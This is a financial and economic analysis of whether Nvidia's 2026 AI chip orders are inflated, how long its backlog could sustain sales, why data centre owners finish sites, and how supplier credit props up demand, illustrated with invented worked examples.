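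A rough check on the neoclouds gives a similar result. Nvidia expected them to increase their installed capacity from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Five gigawatts of Blackwell systems would cost about $125 billion. In the nine months to October, Nvidia sold $120 billion of data centre products to all its non-hyperscale customers, some of which are not neoclouds. These figures are close enough to suggest that there is capacity to install most of the machines, but the comparison is too crude to detect a modest stockpile.

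Customers can exaggerate their chip orders only so far, because the chips need power and buildings. A company with 100 megawatts of power can't run 200 megawatts of chips. When a customer names a site, Nvidia can check the order against the site's size. Huang said Nvidia now works with power companies and with developers of land and buildings, and that this gives it a much clearer view of future demand.

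Deposits are less convincing evidence of firm orders than the buildings. A customer that has paid in advance has a strong reason to take delivery, but Nvidia paid the deposits described in the *2026 Annual Report* to its own suppliers. Some of Nvidia's largest customers now have longer to pay, and a buyer that has paid nothing yet loses less by cancelling.

All this evidence is stronger for the next few quarters than for 2028. Full use of today's machines is a good reason to think customers want the ones arriving this winter, but a much weaker reason to think they will want twice as many in two years.

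### The evidence that the orders are inflated

Buyers in late 2026 have strong reasons to behave as the bullwhip paper predicts, because chips are scarce and Nvidia's usual terms let customers cancel for free. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) recommends that companies seek multi-year allocations, contracts for named quantities and agreed fallbacks, such as an older chip or another region. This is sensible advice for each company, and contracts for named quantities may make orders firmer. But if a company arranges its fallback with a second supplier, both suppliers could include the same need in their forecasts.

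AI labs can cause the same double counting on a larger scale. Suppose a lab wants 1 gigawatt and asks three cloud companies for offers. Each might include that gigawatt in its forecast to Nvidia, which would then see demand for 3 gigawatts. The lab will sign with one company, and the other two will lower their forecasts or look for another tenant. This could plausibly happen because OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several cloud companies, but nobody outside those companies can tell how often it does.

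Nvidia's money also makes some orders possible. The company spent more than $70 billion on shares of partners and customers in fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Kress said in August that labs Nvidia expects to support with its own balance sheet would provide roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, or about $185 billion at the November forecast. These orders are not padded, since the labs may well want every chip, but they depend on Nvidia's continued support. They are not fully independent evidence of demand because Nvidia partly funds them.

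Customers' forecasts are the easiest part of the total to inflate, and Nvidia's claim that demand exceeds supply is based largely on them. Kress said in August that the forecasts implied growth of about 100% in fiscal 2028, but that Nvidia could then supply enough for only 70%. Gerut calculated that 70% growth meant revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion. On that basis, 100% growth would have meant a little over $800 billion. The difference of about $120 billion is a rough measure of unfilled demand.

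Customers would not have to exaggerate their forecasts much to account for the whole shortage. If the forecasts were about 18% above what customers would really buy, real demand would equal the supply Nvidia expected in August. Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% in November, so an overstatement of about 14% would now be enough, assuming customers' forecasts haven't changed. Before the August call, Wall Street analysts expected growth of about 44%. If they had been right about what customers would buy, customers' forecasts would have been about 39% too high. In the bullwhip example, the buyers' first orders were already double what they needed.

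A 14% overstatement would leave Nvidia's sales at the forecast level, but no other customers would be waiting to take the chips that a cancelling buyer gave up. A larger one would leave Nvidia with too many chips on the way, and the company might not find out until supply caught up and customers began to cancel. Nvidia's strong sales in 2026 don't show how large the overstatement is, because customers take delivery on padded orders as well as genuine ones while chips are scarce.

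## How long can a backlog carry sales after new orders fall?

After new orders fall, a chip maker can keep selling as many chips as before until it has filled its backlog of orders. How long that takes depends on how large the backlog is, how many chips the maker can deliver each quarter, how far new orders fall and how many customers cancel.

### The arithmetic

Call the maker's capacity, the most it can deliver in a quarter, K. Call the backlog at the start of the quarter B, and the new orders that arrive during the quarter O. The maker can't deliver more than K, and it can't deliver more than customers have ordered. Its sales, S, are therefore the smaller of two numbers:

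S = min(K, B + O)

To find the backlog at the end of the quarter, add the new orders and subtract the sales:

new B = B + O − S

If quarterly orders (O) are below quarterly capacity (K) and nobody cancels, the maker sells K every quarter and the backlog (B) shrinks by K − O. It runs out after B / (K − O) quarters. From then on, the maker can sell only what customers order, so sales drop to O.

Analysts follow two ratios that contain the same information. The book-to-bill ratio is the value of new orders in a period divided by the value of sales in that period. Above 1, the backlog grows, and below 1 it shrinks. Backlog cover is the backlog divided by quarterly sales, or the number of quarters the maker could keep going if it never received another order. For a maker working at full capacity:

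quarters of full sales = backlog cover / (1 − book-to-bill ratio)

A backlog worth four quarters of sales keeps sales steady for four quarters if orders stop altogether, eight if they halve, 16 if they fall by a quarter and 40 if they fall by a tenth. It can therefore hide a mild slowdown in orders for much longer than a year. Nvidia doesn't publish its quarterly orders, so outsiders can't calculate its book-to-bill ratio.

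### Three makers with the same backlog

In this invented example, three chip makers each have a backlog of 400 and have been selling 100 a quarter. Orders then drop from 100 a quarter to 50 and stay there. The first maker's capacity stays at 100 a quarter. The second has the same capacity, but each quarter its customers cancel 10% of the backlog it held at the start of that quarter. The third has no cancellations, and its capacity grows by 10% a quarter. The table shows each maker's quarterly sales, with its backlog at the end of the quarter in brackets.

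| Quarter | Fixed capacity | Fixed capacity, 10% cancellations | Growing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (350) | 100 (310) | 110 (340) |
| 2 | 100 (300) | 100 (229) | 121 (269) |
| 3 | 100 (250) | 100 (156) | 133 (186) |
| 4 | 100 (200) | 100 (90) | 146 (89) |
| 5 | 100 (150) | 100 (31) | 139 (0) |
| 6 | 100 (100) | 78 (0) | 50 (0) |
| 7 | 100 (50) | 50 (0) | 50 (0) |
| 8 | 100 (0) | 50 (0) | 50 (0) |
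| 9 | 50 (0) | 50 (0) | 50 (0) |

With fixed capacity and no cancellations, sales stay at 100 for eight quarters and then halve.

Cancellations cut the period of full sales to five quarters. In the first quarter the maker receives 50 of new orders and loses 40 of old ones, for a net of 10. Its book-to-bill ratio is 0.5 if it counts new orders alone and 0.1 if it subtracts cancellations. A company that reports only the higher figure will seem able to sustain full sales for much longer than it can.

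Growth in capacity also shortens the delay, because the maker works through the same backlog faster. It makes the fall steeper too, because sales drop to the same 50 from a higher peak. The growing maker's sales reach a record 146 in the fourth quarter and are 66% lower two quarters later. Over the nine quarters, it and the maker with fixed capacity each sell 850, but the growing maker sells more of that early.

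The growing maker's backlog cover also overstates how long its backlog will last. At the start, the backlog equals four quarters of past sales, at 100 a quarter, but it would last less than three quarters at the 146 a quarter the maker will be selling a year later.

Nvidia is growing faster than this. Growth of 75% in a year is about 15% a quarter if spread evenly. At that rate, the maker in the example would sell at full capacity for only four quarters. Its sales would reach 175, then drop to 76 and then to 50. A chip maker whose supply grows at Nvidia's pace needs a much larger backlog to get the same protection as one whose supply is stable.

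### Delivery dates, lead times and prices

The model assumes the maker can ship any order in its backlog as soon as it has the chips. But customers often want delivery on particular dates, because their buildings won't be ready sooner. Suppose the backlog of 400 consists of deliveries of 25 a quarter over the next 16 quarters. When new orders fall to 50 a quarter, sales fall to 75 at once and stay there for four years. An agreement such as AWS's, with deliveries spread over eight quarters, supports sales in each of them, but it can't fill a sudden gap in the next quarter unless AWS can take its chips early.

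A shrinking backlog can also itself reduce orders, because customers who wait less need fewer chips on order. If the wait falls from four quarters to three, a customer can skip a quarter of ordering and still install just as many chips. Orders then fall more than customers' needs do, and the backlog runs down faster than the formula predicts.

The size of a backlog also depends on how the firm sets its prices. *Fluctuations of Demand, Delivery Periods, and Prices* (Zarnowitz, 1962) considers a firm already working at capacity when demand rises. If the firm keeps its price, orders pile up, and it can work through them when demand falls. If it raises its price just enough to hold orders down to what it can make, it has no unusually large backlog when demand falls, but it can then attract customers by cutting the price and offering quicker delivery.

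Nvidia has a long order queue and a price rise due in early 2027, so its revenue could later fall even if it ships as many chips. For example, reversing a 15% price rise would cut revenue by 13% on the same shipments. Kress said in November that she was confident in Nvidia's pricing but did not rule out adjusting it in response to competition, according to the Chinese text of the earnings call in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

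### How much demand could disappear unnoticed

Unfilled demand can also sustain sales. In August 2026, customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia had only enough supply to grow about 70%. If fiscal 2027 revenue is 100, customers wanted 200 and Nvidia could deliver about 170. Demand could therefore fall about 15%, from 200 to 170, without reducing sales.

The table shows what would happen if buyers that each accounted for 15% of the original demand left one after another.

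| Buyers that leave | Remaining demand | Sales | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 170 | 70% |
| One | 170 | 170 | 70% |
| Two | 140 | 140 | 40% |
| Three | 110 | 110 | 10% |

Nvidia could lose one such buyer without any change in its revenue. If it lost a second, growth would fall to 40%. Investors who looked only at sales would blame the second buyer for the whole slowdown, although the first buyer's departure had already removed the excess orders that protected revenue.

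A single buyer with 15% of demand would spend about $120 billion a year. A group of customers in the same trouble could more easily reach that share. Kress expected the leading AI labs to provide about 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2027, according to Eastmoney. The labs that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet should provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. If all those labs stopped buying, growth would fall to 58% if they accounted for none of the unfilled demand, 50% if they accounted for a quarter of it, and 28% if they accounted for all of it.

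Demand probably has less room to fall before it reduces sales than it did in August, because Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% in November. Extra supply lets Nvidia sell more, which leaves less demand unfilled. If customers' forecasts still implied doubling, demand could now fall 12.5% before it reduced sales. If customers instead still wanted the roughly $820 billion of equipment that their August forecasts implied, demand could fall only about 10%, because Nvidia now expects to sell them about $740 billion.

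The November forecast is also harder to interpret. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that investors had wondered whether Nvidia would drop its 70% forecast after a turbulent week. When Kress raised it, she said the new figure took account of whether data centres would be ready, how strong and lasting end demand was, and whether customers could get financing. Nvidia may therefore have left out some orders that it doubts will turn into sales. If so, those orders make up part of the difference between 75% and 100%, and less of it comes from customers who are able to buy but are waiting.

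The backlog protects sales even less if customers over-order. Suppose their forecasts are 10% too high. Real demand is then about 182, and Nvidia can deliver 170, so demand could fall only about 6.5% before sales fell. If a buyer with 15% of real demand left, sales would grow by about 55%, whereas with accurate forecasts the buyer's departure would not reduce growth.

Kress's comments in November suggest that the padding in orders is limited. She said Nvidia charges customers the same prices and, when chips are scarce, looks first at whether a customer's site is ready and its money is in place. That gives customers less reason to exaggerate their orders than if Nvidia filled the same fraction of each one. Rents have also risen, and customers renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, two generations behind Vera Rubin, have paid up to twice the original price. They wouldn't pay more for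 old chips if the clouds had plenty to spare. But high rents are evidence of a shortage today, and the cushion depends on what customers will want in 2027.

Unfilled demand carries over to the next year only if customers wait. The 30 that Nvidia can't deliver in fiscal 2028 could become fiscal 2029 orders, or the customers could buy AMD's GPUs or rent Google's TPUs instead.

### How quickly shipments have followed orders

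Zarnowitz compared the order backlogs of eight groups of American manufacturers between 1948 and 1958. Paper and textile makers had less than one month's shipments on order, makers of non-electrical machinery had about four months' worth, and makers of aircraft, ships and railway equipment had the most. The larger an industry's usual backlog, the less its prices moved when the backlog changed (rank correlation −0.98). The comparison covers only eight industries, but it fits the idea that makers with long queues adjust delivery times more than prices.

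The model predicts that shipments respond very slowly to a modest fall in orders. A chipmaker at full capacity with four months of backlog could keep shipping at the old rate for 40 months after orders fall 10%.

Shipments can start to fall well before a backlog runs out. *The Response of Capital Goods Shipments to Demand over the Business Cycle* (Nalewaik and Pinto, 2012) uses monthly US data on business equipment, excluding defence goods and aircraft. When orders were comfortably above shipments, a 1% fall in orders reduced shipments by less than 0.1% after one quarter. Once orders had dropped to about the level of shipments or below, the same fall reduced shipments by 0.6%.

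The change came at a book-to-bill ratio of about 1, where the model's backlog starts to shrink. Sales in the model don't change at that point, but in the data, manufacturers began to cut shipments while they still had plenty of orders to fill. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, backlogs rose relative to shipments.

Nalewaik and Pinto give two possible explanations. The first is that falls in orders tend to persist in a downturn, so a manufacturer that expects orders to stay low has a reason to slow down early and avoid a sudden stop later. They found that when orders were well above shipments, order growth in one quarter barely predicted growth in the next, but when orders were low, a rapid fall was usually followed by another. The second is that manufacturers may want a larger backlog in bad times, as insurance against worse ones.

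An industry's output also falls long before its total backlog runs out because the backlog is spread unevenly among companies. Some manufacturers have a long queue of orders while others have almost none, and those without a queue must cut output as soon as new orders fall.

The evidence that shipments respond differently at different times is good but not overwhelming. If the response never changed, a difference as large as the one in the quarterly data would appear by chance about 6% of the time in the sample from 1993 to 2011, and 11% of the time in the sample from 1969. Nalewaik and Pinto excluded aircraft because the wait between order and delivery is extremely long. Large AI systems can likewise have long waits, with deliveries agreed up to two years ahead, so AI chip sales may respond more slowly to changes in orders than sales of ordinary machinery.

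AI chip makers also have less reason to slow down early, because a customer that waits too long for a Vera Rubin system may prefer its successor, and a customer that can cancel for free may do so. A maker with a promising product and cancellable orders would probably ship as fast as it could, as assumed in the model. But history suggests that if orders fell below sales, the whole backlog could not be counted on to protect sales.

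### The delay between deciding to invest and ordering

The theory of investment explains why orders can fall sharply even when customers still want more chips. A company invests to replace worn-out equipment and to add more. *Theory of Investment Behavior* gives investment as I = K̇ + δK, where K is now the stock of equipment rather than a maker's capacity, K̇ is the rate at which it grows, and δ is the share that needs replacing each year.

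Suppose customers own 1,000 chips, replace 20% of them each year, and want 50% more. They buy 200 replacements and 500 additional chips, or 700 in total. The next year they own 1,500 and want only 10% more, so they buy 300 replacements and 150 additional chips, or 450 in total. Sales fall 36% even though customers want to own more chips than ever. Orders therefore depend heavily on how fast customers want their computing capacity to grow, and a disappointing forecast can quickly change that.

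Spending lags the decision to invest. In *Investment Behavior in U.S. Manufacturing, 1947-1960*, Jorgenson and Stephenson (1967) tested a theory of investment on 15 industries, estimating how changes in the demand for capital turned into actual spending. They used a distributed lag, which spreads the spending from each decision over several later periods in fixed proportions.

Suppose companies spend 10% of a new project's budget one quarter after deciding on it, then 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% in the next four quarters. The average delay is three quarters. If the value of new projects halves from 100 to 50 a quarter, spending stays at 100 in that quarter and then falls to 95, 85, 65, 55 and 50 over the next five. This decline is gradual, unlike the sudden drop in the backlog model.

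If each company orders its chips when it spends the money, the two delays add up. Orders would then fall slowly, and a chip maker with a fixed capacity of 100 a quarter and a backlog of 400 could keep its sales at 100 for 11 quarters instead of eight. The extra three quarters equal the average delay between decision and order. Sales would still halve abruptly in the twelfth quarter, because the backlog makes up for the gradual fall in orders until it runs out.

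Economy-wide estimates suggest that spending can take a long time to change. Millar (2005), a Federal Reserve economist, found that American investment took at least four quarters to respond to changes in technology, and that the new capacity could take up to eight more quarters to become productive. Together these delays could reach three years, close to the two or three years that Huang said companies need to secure land, power and buildings. But Millar measured how investment responds to new technology, and companies can usually cancel investment plans more quickly than they can make them.

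The delays also add up only if the cause of the slowdown does not affect existing orders. *The Behavior of Investment Commitments and Expenditures* notes that an outside factor may first determine companies' decisions to invest and then their spending. Tighter credit could be one such factor. Lenders who refuse to finance a neocloud's next data centre may also refuse to finance chips it has already ordered, and the chip maker would then lose new orders and part of its backlog in the same quarter.

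## Why would a buyer finish a data centre it would no longer start?

A company that has become less optimistic about AI still has to decide separately whether to finish each data centre it has under construction. It should compare what the finished site will earn with the remaining cost of completing it. Most of the money already spent on land, power connections and buildings is a sunk cost, which the company can't recover and which shouldn't affect the decision. Because a partly built site needs less further spending than a new one, a company can order chips for one data centre in the same month that it refuses to start another.

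### A gigawatt with $20 billion already spent

A gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $60 billion by Huang's estimate on Nvidia's August call, and about $40 billion of that could go to Nvidia. Suppose the owner spends the other $20 billion on land, power, building and cooling before the chips arrive. The outlook then worsens, and the owner expects the finished site to be worth $50 billion, counting all its future earnings after running costs.

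Nobody would start a data centre that would cost $60 billion and be worth $50 billion. But an owner who has already spent $20 billion on it only has to spend another $40 billion, so buying the chips leaves the owner $10 billion better off than leaving the building empty. The project still loses $10 billion overall, compared with $20 billion if the owner abandons it.

Most sites are somewhere between these two cases. In the table, the split of the first $20 billion is invented.

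| Already spent | Still to pay | Worth finishing if the site will be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| $2 billion, on land and power deposits | $58 billion | $58 billion |
| $10 billion, on the shell as well | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $20 billion, on everything except chips | $40 billion | $40 billion |

If the expected value fell to $55 billion, companies would start no new sites and drop those where they had bought only the land, but they would finish any site that already had a shell. Below $40 billion, even a completed building would stay empty unless Nvidia cut its prices. Nvidia could afford to, because its gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July 2026, so equipment that sells for $40 billion costs it about $10 billion to supply. A price cut would keep chips shipping, but Nvidia's revenue would still fall.

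Sunk costs protect chip sales less as chips make up more of a data centre's cost. Huang said a gigawatt cost about $30 billion some five years ago, and Nvidia's share was about $18 billion with Hopper. At those prices, the owner of a finished building would still buy the chips unless the site's value fell more than 40% below its full cost. With Vera Rubin, that limit is a third. Huang expects Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt to keep rising. If it reached $60 billion and other costs stayed at $20 billion, the limit would fall to a quarter.

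### What else the owner could do

The owner could sell the site. If the site would be worth $50 billion when finished, the owner would gain from selling at any price above $10 billion. But a buyer would pay that much only if it expected to earn more than $50 billion from the site, which would usually require installing chips. A sale or lease therefore tends to change who orders the chips without cancelling the order. The exception is a buyer that wants the building for something else. Huang estimated that a gigawatt of ordinary computing once held only $3 billion to $5 billion of equipment, so if a site were converted to ordinary servers, the makers of AI chips would lose almost the whole order.

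The owner could lose money by choosing cheaper chips. Blackwell systems cost about $25 billion per gigawatt, but the site's power is limited, and Nvidia says Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra. If the real difference were only threefold and income rose in line with throughput, a site worth $50 billion with Vera Rubin would be worth about $17 billion with Blackwell, which is less than the Blackwell systems would cost.

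Filling only part of the building is a more serious threat to chip sales. An owner serves its best-paying customers first, so the first half of the site may be worth $35 billion and the second half $15 billion. If the chips for each half cost $20 billion, the owner would fill the first half and leave the second empty, even though the whole site would be worth more than its chips cost.

The owner could also wait. Suppose the site is equally likely to be worth $70 billion or $30 billion, and the owner will learn which within a year. If it buys the chips now for $40 billion, it gains $10 billion on average. If it waits, it will buy only if the site is worth $70 billion, so it gains either $30 billion or nothing, an average of $15 billion. Even if a year's delay costs $3 billion, waiting is better. If the two possible values were $60 billion and $40 billion, waiting would gain only $7 billion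 on average after the cost of delay, and the owner would buy at once.

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) models projects of this kind, in which a company pays in stages, can build only so fast and earns nothing until the project is finished. With moderate uncertainty, the model shows that investing whenever value exceeds cost can lead to gross over-investment. Greater uncertainty also reduces investment more when companies can adjust their spending as news arrives than when their spending is fixed in advance.

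In 2026, waiting is expensive because rents are high and an owner that cancels its chip order loses its place in the queue. Huang said he had heard that data centres now earn back their investment in less than a year. If so, a year's delay would cost far more than the $3 billion in the example. But he was repeating hearsay about his own company's products, and SiliconANGLE wrote that the whole cycle depends on the claim being right.

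Owners would lose less by waiting in a slowdown, because rents would be lower and the queue shorter. Better chips would also be coming. Kerravala lists Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028. Owners would therefore be more likely to pause after a sudden loss of confidence, when nobody knows what a site is worth, than during a gradual slowdown.

The owners' decisions also affect each other. If everyone with a nearly finished building fills it, the added capacity will push rents down. A site that looked worth $50 billion may then be worth only $35 billion, and owners of sites due to open later will stop building.

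### Time-to-build models

Economists have studied the effect of construction time on investment for decades. Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, modelled the American economy on the assumption that new equipment and buildings take several quarters to complete and produce nothing until they are finished. Their projects take four quarters, and companies spend a quarter of the cost in each. Investment in any quarter is therefore

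I = ¼ (S₀ + S₁ + S₂ + S₃)

where S₀ is the full cost of the projects that companies start in that quarter, S₁ the cost of those they started one quarter earlier, and so on. This is a distributed lag with equal shares, so if starts drop from 100 a quarter to 50 and stay there, investment falls to 87.5, then 75, 62.5 and 50.

Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, argue that the planning phase matters more than construction. In a survey of industrial projects they cite, the average project took 22 months, and the first seven went to planning, which costs little. A cut in new projects therefore barely affects spending at first. Planning also prevents companies from raising investment quickly after good news. Adding a planning phase to their model helps explain why business investment lags behind output. Construction time alone had a more modest effect. Kydland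 and Prescott found that a four-quarter construction period gave mostly similar results to a one-quarter period.

An AI data centre is an extreme case because about two thirds of the money goes on chips, which are bought last. Suppose each site takes eight quarters, with land and building costs spread evenly over the first seven and the chips bought in the eighth. Suppose also that companies have been starting sites with a combined budget of 100 each quarter, and then cut that to 50.

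| Quarter after the cut | Land and buildings | Chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 1 | 31 | 67 | 98 |
| 4 | 24 | 67 | 90 |
| 7 | 17 | 67 | 83 |
| 8 | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Chip spending stays the same for seven quarters and then halves. Construction spending starts to fall immediately, but it is a small part of capex, so total capex falls only 17% over those seven quarters.

Actual chip sales would fall less abruptly because some sites take longer to build than others. xAI completed Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion site will probably take four to five years. Lucca, in *Essays in Investment and Macroeconomics*, modelled projects of uncertain length, and the results matched how total investment responds to shocks.

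These examples also assume that owners finish every site they start. The example of waiting shows why some would not, so seven quarters is the longest delay that construction alone could cause in this case.

### Longer projects for larger sums

If larger projects take longer, the delay should grow as companies spend more on AI. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power a company wants adds about a year to the time between planning and use.

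| Main constraint | Investment by one lab | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

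According to the essay, investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once. They will pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so longer lead times slow the whole process. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing equipment in 2025, and the value of that equipment was multiplying by about 2.2 each year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but the essay's estimate with longer lead times is around 2035.

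Epoch AI also gave reasons for doubt. A tenfold increase might add as little as four months. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and Colossus showed how quickly a determined builder can work. Investors may also find ways to judge the returns before a system is in use.

Growth in the size of the largest sites has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. In Microsoft's July earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company had added 88 data centres in its financial year and was bringing capacity online "faster than ever". These results don't refute the essay, which was about a lab's total stock of computing equipment. Companies also had much smaller budgets when they planned many of the sites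 that opened in 2026.

Chip supply has become a problem, as the essay's table suggests. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it.

When sites take longer to build, more of them are unfinished at any time. If companies start 10 gigawatts a year and each site takes one year, they have 10 gigawatts under construction and about $400 billion of Vera Rubin systems still to buy. If each site takes three years, those figures rise to 30 gigawatts and $1.2 trillion. But many of those sites would be at an early stage, when owners have spent little and can still cancel.

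### Contracts with customers and landlords

Cloud companies have already sold much of the capacity they are building, as their backlog of more than $2 trillion shows. Suppose a tenant has promised a cloud company $55 billion to use a site that would now earn only $30 billion on the open market. The contract makes it worth spending $40 billion on chips for a building the company would otherwise leave empty.

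The contract helps only while the tenant can pay, and a single tenant can account for a lot of capacity. In 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to VectorShift. A cloud company could also fulfil a contract with chips that other customers had stopped using, instead of buying new ones.

The $2 trillion is also less than it seems, because the five largest hyperscalers are expected to spend about $2.1 trillion on capex in 2026 and 2027 together, and cloud companies must also pay for electricity and staff out of their customers' payments.

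Leases bind cloud companies more tightly. A company that rents a building hasn't spent the $20 billion in the example, but it has promised to pay rent for many years whether or not it installs any chips. Unless it can find another tenant, it can't avoid that expense. *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (Irish Times, July 2026) describes the company's rush to secure buildings. Microsoft's annual filing listed $329.1 billion of leases signed but not yet begun on 30 June 2026, mostly for data centres, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier.

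The total doesn't show how many chips Microsoft will buy. BTW Media points out that Microsoft hasn't published where the buildings are, how much power they will have, how much rent begins each year or what share of the leases is conditional.

Leases can also make capex misleading, because an accounting change can lower it without a cut in investment. In July, Microsoft extended the assumed useful life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life generally counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so it can become an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out. CFO Dive reported that the change reduced Microsoft's expected capex for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans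 to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that finance chief Amy Hood said the company's investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged.

Hyperscalers also sign purchase commitments for equipment and construction. A construction contract can be hard to leave once work has begun, so a buyer often has a firmer commitment to the chips through the building than through the chip order, which it can cancel.

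### When the building is late

Chip sales can also fall while buyers' plans stay the same, because customers can't use chips without a powered building. According to an Epoch AI essay, large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Nvidia has begun to guarantee some sites itself.

While other customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia can send those meant for a delayed site to a customer whose building is finished. Once no one is waiting, a delay at the site pushes the sale into a later quarter.

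Suppose the sites due to open each quarter need 100 units of chips, and a fifth of them start opening two quarters late. Chip sales fall to 80 for two quarters. In the third quarter, sales return to 100 because the first late sites open, even though a fifth of the sites due that quarter are also late. If companies had cancelled a fifth of their sites instead, sales would have been the same for the first two quarters but would then have stayed at 80.

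Microsoft's latest results could fit either explanation. Its capex was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, against a forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). The shortfall could come from late buildings, late chips, leases that began later than planned or a decision to spend less. Azure's 48% growth makes weak demand an unlikely reason, but it doesn't show which of these caused the shortfall.

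Nvidia's sales in the same quarter suggest that late buildings were not the main constraint. Sales to hyperscalers rose 23% from the previous quarter, and sales to everyone else rose 18%. In August, Kress had expected non-hyperscale customers to drive most of the quarter's growth, and sales to hyperscalers to grow faster later, as the supply of Vera Rubin increased. Hyperscalers evidently had room for more equipment than Nvidia had expected to sell them. In 2026, late buildings have probably affected which customers got chips more than how many chips Nvidia sold. They could reduce total sales in 2027 or 2028 if chip production catches up with demand before enough buildings have power.

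## Can the chip maker's credit keep sales going when customers run short of money?

A chip maker whose customers run short of cash can let them pay later, buy their shares, guarantee their rent or promise to rent back some of their computing capacity. These forms of supplier credit work well when the customer will have the money later. Otherwise, they only postpone the fall in sales, and the chip maker also loses some of what it lent.

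### From credit to a recorded sale

Nvidia records a sale when it hands over the goods, not when the customer pays. A neocloud with 90 days to pay could have its machines running and earning rent before it pays Nvidia anything. But accounting rules let Nvidia record the revenue only if it will probably collect the money.

Each extension of payment terms raises sales only once. Suppose customers can pay 100 a quarter for equipment, and Nvidia gives them 15 more days to pay. About a sixth of a quarter's bills now fall due later, so for one quarter they can buy about 116. Their purchases then fall back to 100 unless Nvidia extends the terms again.

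Buying shares in a customer has a less direct effect. An AI lab that sells new shares to Nvidia can use the cash to rent capacity from a cloud company, which buys Nvidia's chips to provide it. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion and all of it comes back as chip orders. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia spends $2.5 billion to supply the equipment and reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion. The shares count as an asset, so buying them doesn't reduce that profit. If the lab later fails, Nvidia writes off the $10 billion. Its overall loss is only $2.5 billion, but it reports the $7.5 billion profit in one year and the $10 billion loss in another.

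A lease guarantee helps a developer borrow the money to build a data centre. The lender wants to know that the tenant can pay rent for many years, and may refuse the loan if the tenant is a young AI company. Nvidia then promises to cover the rent if the tenant defaults, and the lender makes the loan. Nvidia spends nothing at that point. The tenant, or a cloud company working for it, still has to find the money for the chips, which cost about twice as much as the rest of the site.

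At the Ohio campus, the guarantee also keeps rivals' chips out. OpenAI's leases there run for 20 years, and the buildings will hold only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions.

In a rent-back deal, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's computing capacity whether or not Nvidia uses it, which helps the neocloud borrow to buy the chips. Nvidia records the whole sale at once, although its payments to the neocloud may stretch over years. Under American accounting rules, if Nvidia paid more than the market price for the capacity, it would have to subtract the excess from its revenue as a discount on the chips.

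Under its agreements with neoclouds, which it calls AI clouds, Nvidia records revenue from the equipment upfront and, if a deal meets certain criteria, later collects a share of what the neocloud earns from other customers. Suppose an agreement gave Nvidia 10% of those earnings above $4 billion a year (invented terms). If the neocloud earned $5 billion from other customers, Nvidia would collect $100 million. If it earned $3 billion, Nvidia would collect nothing and might have to pay for idle capacity.

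### How much credit Nvidia has given

The table shows Nvidia's support for customers in July and August 2026. Most of the figures come from NVIDIA's commentary on the July quarter.

| Form of support | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid customer bills | $63.1 billion | About 60 days' sales |
| Shares in AI labs | Nearly $50 billion | Already paid |
| Promises to buy more shares, mainly in AI companies and their financiers | $25 billion | $18 billion by January 2027 |
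| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | $6 billion to $8 billion a year from fiscal 2028 |
| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass to other companies | $20 billion | Mostly after fiscal 2031 |
| Lease guarantees | Up to $108.5 billion | Only if a tenant defaults |

The guarantees consist of $105 billion for the Ohio site and $3.5 billion for some neoclouds' leases. Nvidia also has the option to support about 3.8 more gigawatts in Ohio.

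NVIDIA's days sales outstanding rose from 45 in April to 60 in July. The extra 15 days equal about $16 billion of sales at that quarter's rate. Cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion even though revenue rose. NVIDIA attributed the fall to taxes and to changes in working capital, which includes customers' unpaid bills.

The chip maker's credit to customers kept growing in the October quarter. Lee (2026), in *엔비디아 3분기 실적 1,158억 달러, 외상은 왜 더 빨리 늘었나*, calculated that customers' unpaid bills grew 143% in a year, to $81 billion, while revenue grew 103%. By the same calculation, unpaid bills equaled about 64 days of sales, so payment times lengthened much less than in the previous quarter.

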